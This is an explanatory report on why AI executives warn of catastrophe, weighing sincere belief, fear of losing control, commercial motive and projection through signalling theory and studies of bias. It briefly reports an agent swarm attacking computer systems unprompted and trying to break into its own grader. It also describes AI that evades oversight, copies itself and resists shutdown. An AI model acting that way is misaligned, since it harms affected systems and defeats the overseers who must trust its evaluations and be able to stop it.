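# Why AI Leaders Say They Fear AI: Loss of Control, Real Danger, Commercial Motive or Projection

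## What AI leaders have warned of, and what the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is an unusual industry because several of its leaders say publicly that their product could cause a catastrophe. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk of xAI. All four have continued to build AI, and their companies are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable models. In this report, "alarm" means a statement by someone who leads, funds or works at an AI developer that AI could cause catastrophe. Observers disagree about the reasons for such alarm. Some think the speakers mean what they say, others suspect they want to sell their products or gain power, and a few think they are attributing their own traits to AI.

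The feared catastrophe has two broad forms, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* set out for a general audience. People might use very powerful AI as a weapon, or to make one, or they might lose control of the AI itself. The worst outcomes, human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, are called existential risks. Insiders express their fear as a number called p(doom), the probability of doom. Musk has said about 20%, and Amodei 10 to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies today's AI, has said 10 to 20%, but also that anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess. Some speakers mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so it makes little sense to compare Musk's number with Amodei's.

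### The warnings from 2014 to 2026

In August 2014 Elon Musk speculated on Twitter that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On 24 October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and he asked for regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said, in the version of his remarks that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published. He added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon, and it never works out. Musk ran a car company and a rocket company at the time, but Entrepreneur pointed out in *Elon Musk* that he had also invested in AI firms, including Vicarious. He therefore already had something to gain or lose if people believed his warning,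 though only as an investor, since he didn't help found OpenAI until the end of 2015.

In 2023 the heads of the leading companies joined in these warnings. An open letter that spring called for a pause in AI development. Musk signed it, but many other technology leaders disagreed, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Altman, Amodei and Hassabis instead signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which was released on 30 May and called for less. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed too. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories.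 The organisers confirmed each one by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The statement doesn't specify a mechanism or a date, or anything in particular for its signatories to do.

Critics answered within hours. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories believed the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee, they wrote, harms already under way deserved more attention than extinction. The three critics thought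 most signatories held the second view. The gap in their demand for a shutdown is that it assumes one company's exit would make everyone safer, which the leaders deny.

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published papers on recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, appeared on 4 June. It reported internal figures showing that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Favaro and Clark described three possible futures: progress stalls; AI automates most of its own development while people still choose the direction; or AI takes over the whole process. They thought the evidence pointed to the second. They warned that under full automation, rare faults in today's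 models could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control of the models.

They wrote that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development, and that Anthropic expected to do so itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They set this condition because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever carries on while the rest stop could take the lead. One company could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would accomplish much less, since it would mainly change who was in front.

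OpenAI took a somewhat different line, arguing in a report on 3 June that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Five days later, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". OpenAI had already proposed in 2023 an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to limit how fast AI capability grows. *Built for broad benefit* also named an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals.

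News reports made both papers sound more dramatic than they were. Daily Sabah reported that OpenAI predicted recursive self-improvement by March 2028, but Altman and Pachocki wrote only that by then AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, described the papers as calls for a global slowdown, and noted that in the same fortnight both companies released new flagship models and filed confidentially to go public. Speeding up would contradict a demand for a slowdown, but not a request for the means to slow down later if rivals do too, which requires a company to give up nothing in the meantime.

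In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

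On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took a much less conditional position than before, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace". He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked computer systems without being asked to, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The swarm had also tried to break into the program that graded its performance. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

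His plan had three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
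3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify it.

He stressed that none of this meant halting the training of models. He said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, the year he signed the extinction statement, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology in bacteria.

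*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Musk's whole endorsement was "Dario is right". Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This was much less than Amodei had asked for. Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption from competition law, which Amodei thought some kinds of coordination might require. Musk and Amodei also had business ties. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* observed that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centres. Zee News' *It can take over the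 internet* (2026) quoted Altman as saying that safety concerns made this an "ill-advised" moment to list OpenAI on the stock market. In the same weeks, training runs were paused and a researcher's resignation was widely publicised.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable.

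### The leaders who do not sound it

Many people with similar knowledge and similar money at stake do not give such warnings. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips most frontier developers depend on, rejects the alarm, and so does Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the 2023 post announcing the extinction statement on the web forum LessWrong, said that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed it but "notably not Meta". By July 2026, however, Meta's own chief scientist had signed "Pacing the Frontier", so a company's scientists can take a different position from the company.

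Yann LeCun is the best-known scientist on this side. He led AI research at Meta in 2023 and shares the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but he did not sign when they did (IT Brew, 2023). He has since founded his own company, AMI Labs, and still considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one.

Simple explanations of the alarm have trouble accounting for these refusals. If alarm is good for business, it is unclear why Nvidia and Meta, which are in much the same business as the companies raising it, have not done the same. Understanding the technology doesn't seem to be enough to cause alarm either, since LeCun understands it and is not alarmed.

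### What "losing control" can mean

People often ask whether AI leaders warn about AI because it is dangerous or because they are afraid of losing control. That question is ambiguous because "losing control" can refer to quite different losses.

Loss of human control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Axios wrote that this would take a system that evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as Axios summarised it, found that AI systems at the time were not capable of this. Amodei puts loss of control first in his list of risks in the September essay. Loss of control is one of the dangers of the technology, so the question does not offer a real choice between fearing that loss and fearing the technology's dangers.

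Loss of control can also mean that a leader or company loses its say over AI to a rival, a government or the public, even if the AI works exactly as intended. Anthropic lost some of this control in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The public can take control away too. In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column described the AI companies' worst-case scenario as one in which they "lose full control of the politics" and both parties rush to slow or stop AI before an election.

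Some fears fall under both headings. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in a January essay that an earlier Axios column, *Behind the Curtain* (2026), quoted at length. An authoritarian state with the best AI would endanger a great many people, and it would also be a competitor that had beaten Anthropic. But in the same essay Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. Someone who cared only about keeping his own hold on AI would have had little reason to bring that up.

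Finally, an elite can lose its social position. Founders and engineers owe their standing to being unusually good at intellectual work, and they lose that distinction when a machine does the work better. Favaro and Clark quoted an unnamed Anthropic employee who felt, on days when everything ran smoothly, that "nothing I do matters" because AI did it all better and faster. The feeling evidently exists inside the companies, but the employee was talking about a working day and did not connect the feeling to extinction.

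So "dangerous, or afraid of losing control?" offers a real choice only if "control" means the leader's own control or the standing of the leader's class.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that AI leaders warn of danger because they believe it is real. Axios' September column takes this view of AI company staff, saying that they spend their days with models the public will not see for weeks and that to them the danger is "a clear reality, not hype". This explanation still has to account for why people who believe AI is dangerous keep building it. Amodei's answer is that if careful companies abstained, authoritarian powers would end up controlling AI.

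Or the speakers may fear losing their own control over AI, and warn of its dangers because the remedies they propose would secure that control. Lazar and colleagues came close to this view in 2023, when they argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, and that the rules industry leaders had proposed would "further cement their power". Their claim is about the effect of the proposals, and doesn't show that the leaders wanted that effect.

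According to the commercial explanation, AI leaders raise alarm because it can help their companies attract investors, customers and recruits, win favourable rules, or deflect criticism. Gary Marcus, an academic and a prominent critic of AI hype, told Daily Sabah that the talk of a slowdown in June 2026 struck him as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public backlash. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of spreading fear so that government regulation will sideline its competitors, and LeCun has made a similar argument. Economists call this outcome regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated companies rather than the public.

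Projection means unknowingly attributing one's own traits or impulses to someone or something else. In a 2017 essay, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technology executives who imagine a ruthless, endlessly expanding machine are picturing how their own companies behave.

The four explanations do not exclude one another. A chief executive can believe in the danger, want to be the one who manages it, and notice that saying so helps to raise money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies this reasoning to Amodei's September essay. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. The mixture may differ between leaders, and may also change over time in the same leader. Musk, for example,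 had different things to gain as an investor in 2014 than as an AI developer and landlord in 2026.

### Why a motive does not settle whether the warning is correct

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that some tiles have slipped above the back bedroom. He would earn money from the repair, and that may be his only reason for calling, but anyone with a ladder can check whether the tiles have slipped. Concluding that the roof is sound because the roofer wants the work would be an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. It would be the same mistake to conclude that the roof is about to collapse because the roofer sincerely believes it is.

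Some criticism of the AI leaders avoids the fallacy because it leaves out their motives. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, says the real danger is already here, in lost jobs, wider surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Readers can test her claim against evidence about jobs and surveillance without knowing Altman's motives.

A roofer's motive matters when nobody else can check the roof. The householder then has only the roofer's word, and how far to rely on it depends partly on whether he would have said the same about a sound roof. Outsiders are often in that position with AI. The companies work with unreleased models and early results from models still in training, so the public and the government cannot fully check their leaders' warnings about what is coming.

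## How a sincere warning could be told from a useful one

An AI leader who believes in the danger could give the same speech as one who merely finds alarm useful. To tell them apart, an outsider has to find something the believer would do and the other probably would not. Economists have long studied this problem in other settings, such as hiring, where an applicant knows more about their own ability than the employer does and may have reason to misstate it.

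### Why a speech carries little information

Aumann and Hart's *Long Cheap Talk* (2003) describes cheap talk as plain conversation that binds nobody and does not itself change what anyone gains. People can therefore say such things whether or not they believe them. Cheap talk can still be true and useful, but how much a listener can learn from it depends on how far the speaker and the listener want the same thing.

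Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a sender who knows more than the receiver. The sender transmits a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In effect, the sender reveals only which of several ranges his information falls in.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only the head of an AI company knows the figure. The public wants to be exactly as cautious as the danger warrants. The company head wants ten points more caution, perhaps because it helps his firm. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants. If the public believed his figures, he would add ten to all of them, and the public, knowing this, would stop believing them.

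A company head can still be believed if he sends a cruder message, saying only "low" when the danger is under 30 and "high" when it is over 30. The public responds to "low" with a caution of 15 and to "high" with 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If he knows the danger is exactly 30, he wants a caution of 40, which is 25 away from either response, so he has no preference between them. He prefers the response to "low" when the danger is below 30 and the response to "high" when it is above 30, so he has no reason to lie. But if he wanted 25 points of extra caution instead of ten, the public would learn nothing even from this message.

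Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extreme cases. A speaker can reveal everything he knows if he and the listener want the same thing, but if their interests are directly opposed, his talk is "babbling" and the listener learns nothing from it.

So a speech is a poor test of motive. It can inform the public if the leader wants what the public wants, but not if the leader wants people alarmed whether or not the danger is real. Listeners would have to know the motive they are trying to find out before they could decide how much weight to give the words.

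Lying is riskier in some settings than in others. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, as one end of a continuum. At the other end, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Sworn testimony and documents for investors fall somewhere between, because the law punishes some false statements in them. Reputation can also discourage lying. Spence (1973) noted in *Job Market Signaling* that people who expect to deal with the same audience repeatedly have a reason to report accurately now so that the audience believes them later. AI leaders face the same audience year after year, but a warning of a catastrophe at no particular date is very hard to prove false, so an insincere one puts little of their reputation at risk.

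### When an act is a signal

Spence wrote about an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant is and looks at schooling instead. In his example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. Schooling does not raise either group's output, but an amount y costs the less able workers y and the able workers only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

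If the required amount of schooling is 1.5, a less able worker who got it would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the 1 he gets without it. An able worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1. So only the able go to school, and the employer's belief about schooling turns out to be correct. The result is the same for any requirement between 1 and 2.

Schooling can show an employer who is more able because it is harder for less able people. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart. Similarly, an act can show that alarm is sincere only if it is a greater sacrifice for a non-believer than for a believer. Such an act is called a costly signal. Expense alone isn't enough. AI companies spend many billions of dollars on data centres, but company heads have reasons to build them whether or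 not they fear AI, so the spending is not evidence of fear.

A chief executive's speech usually doesn't show whether a warning is sincere, since it takes only an hour and brings the same publicity whether or not the speaker means it. An offer to pause if rivals also pause demands almost as little of the speaker until the rivals accept.

A pause in training can pass the test. Both kinds of leader lose the same revenue, but the believer also reduces a danger he fears. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause costs $100 million and brings $40 million worth of goodwill. The non-believer would lose $60 million overall, so he keeps training. The believer also values the reduction in danger at $80 million, so he comes out $20 million ahead and pauses.

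The same arithmetic shows two ways the signal can fail. First, Spence pointed out in a footnote that schooling may bring other returns, such as status, which count as benefits. Likewise, if a pause also saves the company $70 million in lawsuits, the non-believer gains $10 million by pausing, so both he and the believer pause. Second, if rivals keep training, one company's pause may hardly reduce the danger, as Favaro and Clark argued in June. If the believer values that reduction at only $20 million, he loses $40 million by pausing, so he carries on too. Continuing to build therefore doesn't show that a company's leaders are insincere.

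Employees who resign and forfeit shares give up money that a non-believer would presumably keep. A believer gives it up to stop taking part in something he thinks may end in disaster. But an employee may also leave because he has a better offer elsewhere or thinks the shares are overpriced, and neither reason depends on a fear of extinction. Spence also counted psychological costs, and by that measure a million dollars is a much larger sacrifice for a junior researcher than for a founder with billions. A resignation is also evidence about the beliefs of the person who resigns, and the chief executive who stays may believe something else.

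### How far one piece of evidence should move an observer

In Spence's example the employer can read ability perfectly from schooling. Outsiders cannot read a company head's belief so exactly, because some non-believers pause for reasons nobody outside ever learns and many believers never pause. They can still ask how much likelier the pause is from a believer. Bayes' rule, which prescribes how to revise a belief when evidence comes in, has a simple form for this purpose:

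odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is how much more probable the evidence is if a leader believes in the danger than if he is a marketer who does not believe in it.

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI leader believes his own warnings. The leader then warns of catastrophe a few weeks before his company sells shares. If 80% of leaders who believe their warnings would do this, and 75% of those who warn only as marketing would, the chance that he believes rises only to 80/(80 + 75), or about 52%.

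Next the company makes an expensive pause, which 30% of believers would make and 10% of marketers. The ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 3.2 to 1 and the chance that he believes his warning is now 76%. But suppose the pause also limits the company's legal liability, perhaps because its model has already damaged somebody's computers. Then 24% of marketers might pause, and 36% of believers. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the chance is 62% instead of 76%. A more sceptical observer who began at 20% would apply the same ratios and reach lower figures.

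| Invented evidence | Likelihood ratio | Observer who starts at 50% | Observer who starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before a share sale | 1.07 | 52% | 21% |
| The warning, then an expensive pause | 3 for the pause | 76% | 44% |
| The warning, then a pause that also limits liability | 1.5 for the pause | 62% | 29% |

If the company does not pause, the observer should become slightly less confident that the warning is sincere. On the first set of figures, 70% of believers and 90% of marketers would carry on training, a ratio of 0.78. The observer who had reached 52% would drop to 45%.

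A repeated warning is weaker evidence than the first, because a leader who has given a speech once will probably give it again whatever his motive. Ten warnings with a ratio of 1.07 each would nearly double the odds if they were independent, but the ratio for a repeated speech is even closer to 1.

Most disputes about AI leaders are disputes about these ratios. When Marcus called the talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing", he was in effect putting the ratio below 1 and treating the warning as evidence against sincerity. That is correct only if a marketer would be more likely than a believer to speak up just before a share sale. The sale would give a marketer a reason to speak, but a believer frightened by his newest models would also have one.

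### Believing and gaining at the same time

The calculation so far has set believers against marketers, but a leader can be both. Belief and gain together make four cases.

| | Gains if others believe the warning | Gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes in the danger** | Warns, and profits from it | Warns, perhaps at some cost |
| **Does not believe in it** | Warns because it pays | Has little reason to warn |

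Evidence that a leader profits from alarm, such as a planned share sale, shows that his warning is useful to him but not whether he believes it. Much criticism of AI leaders goes no further than this. Private documents and actions that go against his interests can help show whether he is sincere. Fewer people are disinterested than it seems, since even a professor with no shares may gain attention or grants from a frightening forecast.

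Someone in the top left might have given the same warning for the money alone or for the danger alone, so the question of his "real" motive may have no answer. It is more useful to ask what he would do when the two motives conflict, for instance when a precaution would lower both the danger and the share price.

### Believing what it pays to believe

People in the top left corner may believe in the danger partly because the belief suits them. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested how this could happen in his 1976 foreword to *The Selfish Gene*. If animals deceive one another, natural selection favours those that can spot deception. It should then also favour deceivers who hide some of their motives from themselves, because they give off fewer signs of lying. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, adding that self-deception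 spares people the mental effort of keeping up a conscious lie.

Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, admires the theory but thinks psychologists apply it too widely. He says self-deception requires an audience to deceive and a person who holds two pictures of the facts, an accurate one hidden from himself and a false one that he acts on. Someone with only the false picture is biased, in the way a badly set thermostat is inaccurate. AI leaders have audiences, including investors, recruits and legislators. But nobody has shown that any of them has a calmer and more accurate picture of AI hidden from himself, so calling them biased assumes less than calling them self-deceived.

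Experiments have found this kind of bias. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes one that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues published in 1995. One participant plays a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a road accident, and another plays the driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. Each guesses what the judge awarded, with a bonus for coming within $5,000, and then they bargain for half an hour while legal fees accumulate. If they cannot agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applies. Some participants learn which side they are on before they read the testimony, and others only afterwards.

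People who learned their side before reading the case failed to settle more often than those who learned it afterward. Both groups had the same documents and the same interests when they bargained, so the difference must have come from how they read the case. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded from this and related studies that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Across the series, people playing the motorcyclist guessed an award almost twice as large, on average, as people playing the driver.

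Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (*Creating Convergence*, 1997) ran the case again with 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their own side before bargaining. Among those who weren't asked, the motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's by an average of $21,783, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among those who listed their weaknesses, the gap was $4,676, and 4% of pairs failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped; they expected their opponents to have it but thought they were immune.

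Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their side beforehand again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data shifted most of the credibility to the view that there was no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication a success, and the direction of the bias seems better supported than its size.

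*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports the most relevant experiments for judging AI leaders, because they compared what people said publicly with what they thought privately. In one, 112 people worked in groups of four as the buyer of a company, the seller, and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned extra if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

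Financial incentives made no clear difference to the agents' private valuations. Agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, leaned towards their clients much as the others did. Moore and colleagues attribute this to the agents' accountability to a client whose wishes they knew. If the same is true of AI companies, a researcher there could come to adopt the company's view of AI without owning any shares in it.

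Autor lists the obvious weaknesses of the accident experiment: inexperienced participants, low stakes, and the chance that participants guessed what the experimenter hoped to see. Moore and colleagues partly addressed the inexperience by asking 139 professional auditors to judge a set of difficult accounting cases. Those who imagined the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. A few lines of instructions produced this modest effect, and nobody has run an equivalent experiment over ten years with a fortune at stake.

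The experimenters also assigned the roles, whereas people choose to found or join AI companies. Someone may have done so because they already feared AI and wanted to make it safer. Finding that a person has both the belief and a stake in the company therefore does not show that the stake produced the belief.

These experiments limit what private evidence can prove. A diary or an email can expose a leader who says one thing in public and thinks another. But if he has talked himself into the belief, his diary will express the same fear as his speeches. Personal sacrifices don't settle the question either, because people can give up just as much for a belief they hold for bad reasons.

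It is also unclear which belief would suit an AI leader. The participants in these studies leaned towards whatever helped their side, and a manufacturer would ordinarily lean towards thinking his product safe, so self-interest is an odd explanation for alarm. A more convenient belief for the head of an AI company is that AI is coming whatever anyone does and that he is the right person to build it. He could have fooled himself into believing this and still be right about the danger.

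### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations lead to different expectations, at least in their pure forms. The marketer in the table knows that his warnings are marketing. One who has come to believe them would write and behave in private much as a believer does.

Some evidence fits more than one explanation. A leader who projects his own ruthlessness onto AI is sincerely afraid, so he will write about that fear in his diary and may take real precautions. Strict licensing can appeal both to a company that fears AI and to one that wants to keep competitors out. Economists call this kind of alliance between principled and profit-seeking supporters "bootleggers and Baptists". The timing of a warning is also ambiguous, because a more powerful model tends to bring new dangers and a new round of fundraising at about the same time.

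| Kind of evidence | The danger is real to them | They fear losing their own control | Commercial motive | Projection | Where predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private writing** | The same fear as in public | More worry about who will control AI than about AI itself | Little fear, or talk of alarm as useful | The same fear as in public, perhaps in images that fit the writer's own conduct | Real danger and projection |
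| **Informed people with little to gain** | Roughly as alarmed as the leaders | Less alarmed about AI, perhaps more about the leaders | Less alarmed | Less alarmed, if they differ from the leaders in temperament | All except real danger |
| **Conduct** | Gives up money or a lead where this would reduce the danger | Gives up money before authority | Gives up only what brings a return | Takes real precautions, but goes on competing ruthlessly | Real danger and projection on precautions; all four on continuing to build if rivals do |
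| **Lobbying** | Rules that bind the leader's own company, even at a loss | Rules that leave decisions with the leader or people like him | Rules that burden rivals more, or that are too weak to hurt | Rules aimed at runaway machines more than at companies | Control and commerce on rules that protect established companies; real danger too on strict licensing |
| **Timing** | Alarm rises after new capabilities and accidents | Alarm rises when a rival pulls ahead or a government moves to take charge | Alarm rises before share sales, funding rounds and votes on rules | Alarm stays fairly steady, whatever happens | Real danger and commerce when a new model and a fundraising round arrive together |

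## Explanations that trace the fear to the speakers' psychology and worldview

Some critics accept that AI leaders are sincerely afraid but doubt that AI is the cause. They suspect that these leaders attribute their own habits to an imagined machine, or learned the fear from the people and books around them.

### The machine that resembles a company

In 2017 Elon Musk told Vanity Fair about an imaginary AI built to pick strawberries. As it redesigns itself to pick more, it works out that the best method is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth with strawberry fields, though it means no harm. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, asked why so many technologists take this story seriously when it sounds absurd to most people.

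Chiang began by noting that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is poorly defined. It could as easily be a kind genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems that no human can follow, as a ruthless machine. He thought something must lead technologists to keep imagining the ruthless machine, and he looked for the cause in their workplaces. Like that machine, a start-up pursues one goal and hopes to grow exponentially until it has destroyed its competitors. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

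The strawberry-picking AI never considers whether its plan is a good idea, which almost any adult can do. Chiang called this ability insight, and argued that companies lack it too because capitalism teaches managers to replace their own judgement with the market's. He also compared believers' assumption that nobody could switch the machine off with an internet industry that had grown up almost without regulation.

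Chiang also considered and rejected the commercial explanation. He argued that if the technology giants were spreading fear to distract people from their own conduct, Mark Zuckerberg should have been the loudest, but Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. Chiang concluded that the fears were "probably genuine" but not a sign of a real threat, and that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

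Zuckerberg is just as much a problem for Chiang's own theory. "Move fast and break things" was Facebook's motto, and Chiang cited it as a possible guiding rule for an AI that destroys civilisation. If running a company by that rule leads people to imagine such an AI, Zuckerberg should have been terrified, but he wasn't. Chiang could answer that ruthlessness produces the fear only in people who already take superintelligence seriously, but then ruthlessness alone doesn't explain who is afraid.

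Chiang added that the billionaires accepted ruthlessness in themselves and began to worry only when someone else might be better at it. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* similarly describes AI leaders as trusting their own future superintelligence and expecting their rivals' to be a disaster. Musk accused Google DeepMind in 2016 of wanting one mind to rule the world, but now considers xAI fit to build such a mind. That looks at least as much like fear of losing his own control as like projection.

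### Alpha males, apex predators and repercussions

Two years before Chiang, the psychologist Steven Pinker offered a similar diagnosis, but he saw the psychology of men, rather than the behavior of companies, in the fear. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his view, natural selection gave humans a drive to dominate along with their ability to reason, but an engineer can build the reasoning without the drive. Pinker found it telling that so few of the people predicting catastrophe imagine an AI that develops "along female lines", able to solve problems and uninterested in conquest.

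Pinker described a conceptual confusion that people of any temperament could have. Stephen Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) connects the habit of equating intelligence with dominance to the history of intelligence testing, eugenics and colonialism, and argues that this habit fosters fear of superintelligence. This history can explain why the idea comes easily to people, but it can't show who holds it today.

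In her 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford, who studies AI's effects on society, called the talk of an existential threat a distraction from the discrimination that engineers were already building into algorithms. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she observed that the loudest voices in the debate belonged to affluent white men, and that for them the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". This explanation requires only that a leader be so secure that nothing weaker could hurt him, not that he resemble the predator. But plenty of affluent white men in the industry are not worried, so security alone can't explain the fear.

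The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thinks technology billionaires fear the repercussions of their own acts. In *Survival of the Richest* (2022), he recalled wealthy men asking him how they could keep control of the guards at their private shelters after society collapsed. On this view, a man who has treated others as expendable expects something stronger to treat him the same way. He may be aware of what he has done, so Rushkoff's account doesn't depend on an unconscious process. Some executives do privately fear a public revolt, but their fear of angry people does little to explain a fear of machines.

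*What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, 2026) suggests that the fear may come from vanity, the "ego gratification" of believing that the fate of humanity depends on one's work. But vanity would attract someone to promises of paradise as readily as to warnings of extinction, so it explains why the claims are so grand better than why they are so pessimistic.

### What a resemblance can prove

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that a company and a superintelligent AI would be alike, but gave a different reason. Both are optimisers, systems that push hard towards one goal and neglect whatever the goal leaves out. Everyone who works at Facebook knows that people value time with their friends offline, but the company gains nothing by acting on it. Alexander expected future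 AI to be in a similar position. If he is right, we would expect to see the resemblance if the danger were real, so it can't count as evidence against the danger. He compared Chiang to someone who notices that fusion power plants resemble stars and concludes that nobody will ever build one.

Resemblances are also very easy to find. Alexander showed this with a mock explanation of black holes, in which Einstein pictured stars that swallow everything near them because star physicists like him drain university money away from the humanities. A clever critic could do the same for almost any scientist and any theory, whether or not the scientist was projecting. In the terms of the previous section, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so such a resemblance should hardly change an observer's mind.

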